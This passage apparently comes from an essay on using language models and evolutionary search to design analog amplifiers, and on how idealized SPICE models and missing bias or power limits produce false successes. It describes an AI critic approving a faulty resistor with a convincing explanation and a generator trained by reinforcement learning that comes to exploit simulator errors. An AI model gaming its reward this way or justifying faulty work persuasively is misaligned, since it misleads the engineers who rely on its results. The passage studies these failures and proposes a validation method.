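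The Critic could in principle flag a 521 Ω resistor across a 15 V supply, as a human reviewer would, but it could also approve the resistor with a convincing explanation. An ordinary program that compares the simulated operating point with fixed limits would be more reliable.

Speed and success rates give little information about the two earlier faults, idealized device models and missing limits on bias and power. To judge a generated amplifier, an engineer also needs to know which device model the simulator used, whether the specification limited supply current, and whether each transistor stayed in its intended operating region. Success rates obtained with a default square-law model and with a foundry's 130 nm model are not directly comparable, even if both come from SPICE.

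A language model that proposes a few circuits is less likely than a large evolutionary search to produce one that scores well only because of an error in the device model. If one candidate in 100,000 is such a circuit, the chance of finding one among 20 proposals is about 0.02%. The 56 million candidates of Koza's 96 dB run would include about 560, and selection would favor them over valid circuits with lower scores.

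The advantage shrinks when simulation results train the generator. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each result and adjusts its future choices to increase that reward. A reward calculated from SPICE results plays the same role as a fitness measure in an evolutionary search. Training may involve a very large number of simulations, and each high reward for a false result makes the generator more likely to produce similar circuits. Idealized device models or missing limits on bias and power would therefore mislead the generator much as they mislead an evolutionary search.

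Žaloudek and Sekanina's validation would work for these systems too. Researchers could take every circuit that passed the generator's own test, simulate it again with a foundry model at several temperatures and process corners, and publish the share that still met the specification, along with each circuit's supply current.
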